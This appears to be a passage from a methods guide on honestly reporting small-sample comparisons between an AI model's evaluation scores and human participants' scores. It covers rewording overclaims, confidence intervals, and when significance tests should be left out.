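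**"No difference was found between the model and the participants"** is inaccurate, because the study found a difference of 2.5 points but had too little data to show whether the true averages differ. A better version is: "The model averaged 2.5 points more than the participants, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.9 to 5.9 points (p = 0.14)."

Readers may take "The model outperformed most participants" as a claim about most people, and they can't tell whether it refers to the average run or the best one. A better version is "The model's average was higher than the scores of six of the eight participants. Individual runs beat between four and seven of them." If the evaluator wants to generalise, six of eight gives a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of 35% to 97% for the share of people like these participants who would score below the model's average of 14.

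### When to leave out the test

If the only two participants scored 9 and 15 on a test with scores from 0 to 20, the 95% confidence interval for the human average would run from −26 to 50. Reporting the two scores is clearer than reporting that interval or a p-value based on it.

With one run, the evaluator can still use the Crawford–Howell test if there are enough participants, but should not test the model's average. Grading the same output five times doesn't add independent results. Similarly, Cumming and colleagues advise biologists who show one "representative" experiment to leave out error bars and p-values, because repeated measurements from one experiment still give only one independent result.

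Opinions differ about samples of three or four scores on each side. Curtis and colleagues want data sets with fewer than five independent results to be labelled "exploratory" or "preliminary", with no comparative test, though they admit that the cutoff of five is arbitrary. Their rule is simple to enforce, but it would prevent evaluators from testing some very large differences that Welch's test can detect at those sizes. If the evaluator planned the test, reporting Welch's interval next to all the scores is reasonable.

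The evaluator should also leave out a test that could not have given a significant result, such as a Mann–Whitney test on three runs and three participants. Nor should the evaluator test a comparison that someone thought of only after seeing the scores, since the p-value would not have its usual meaning. The report can instead describe the pattern and suggest testing it on new data. A claim about only the people and runs in the study, such as who scored highest that day, needs no test.

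A descriptive report needs the same details about recruitment, time, tools and exclusions as any other report. It can also include the number of participants and runs that a more informative study would need.
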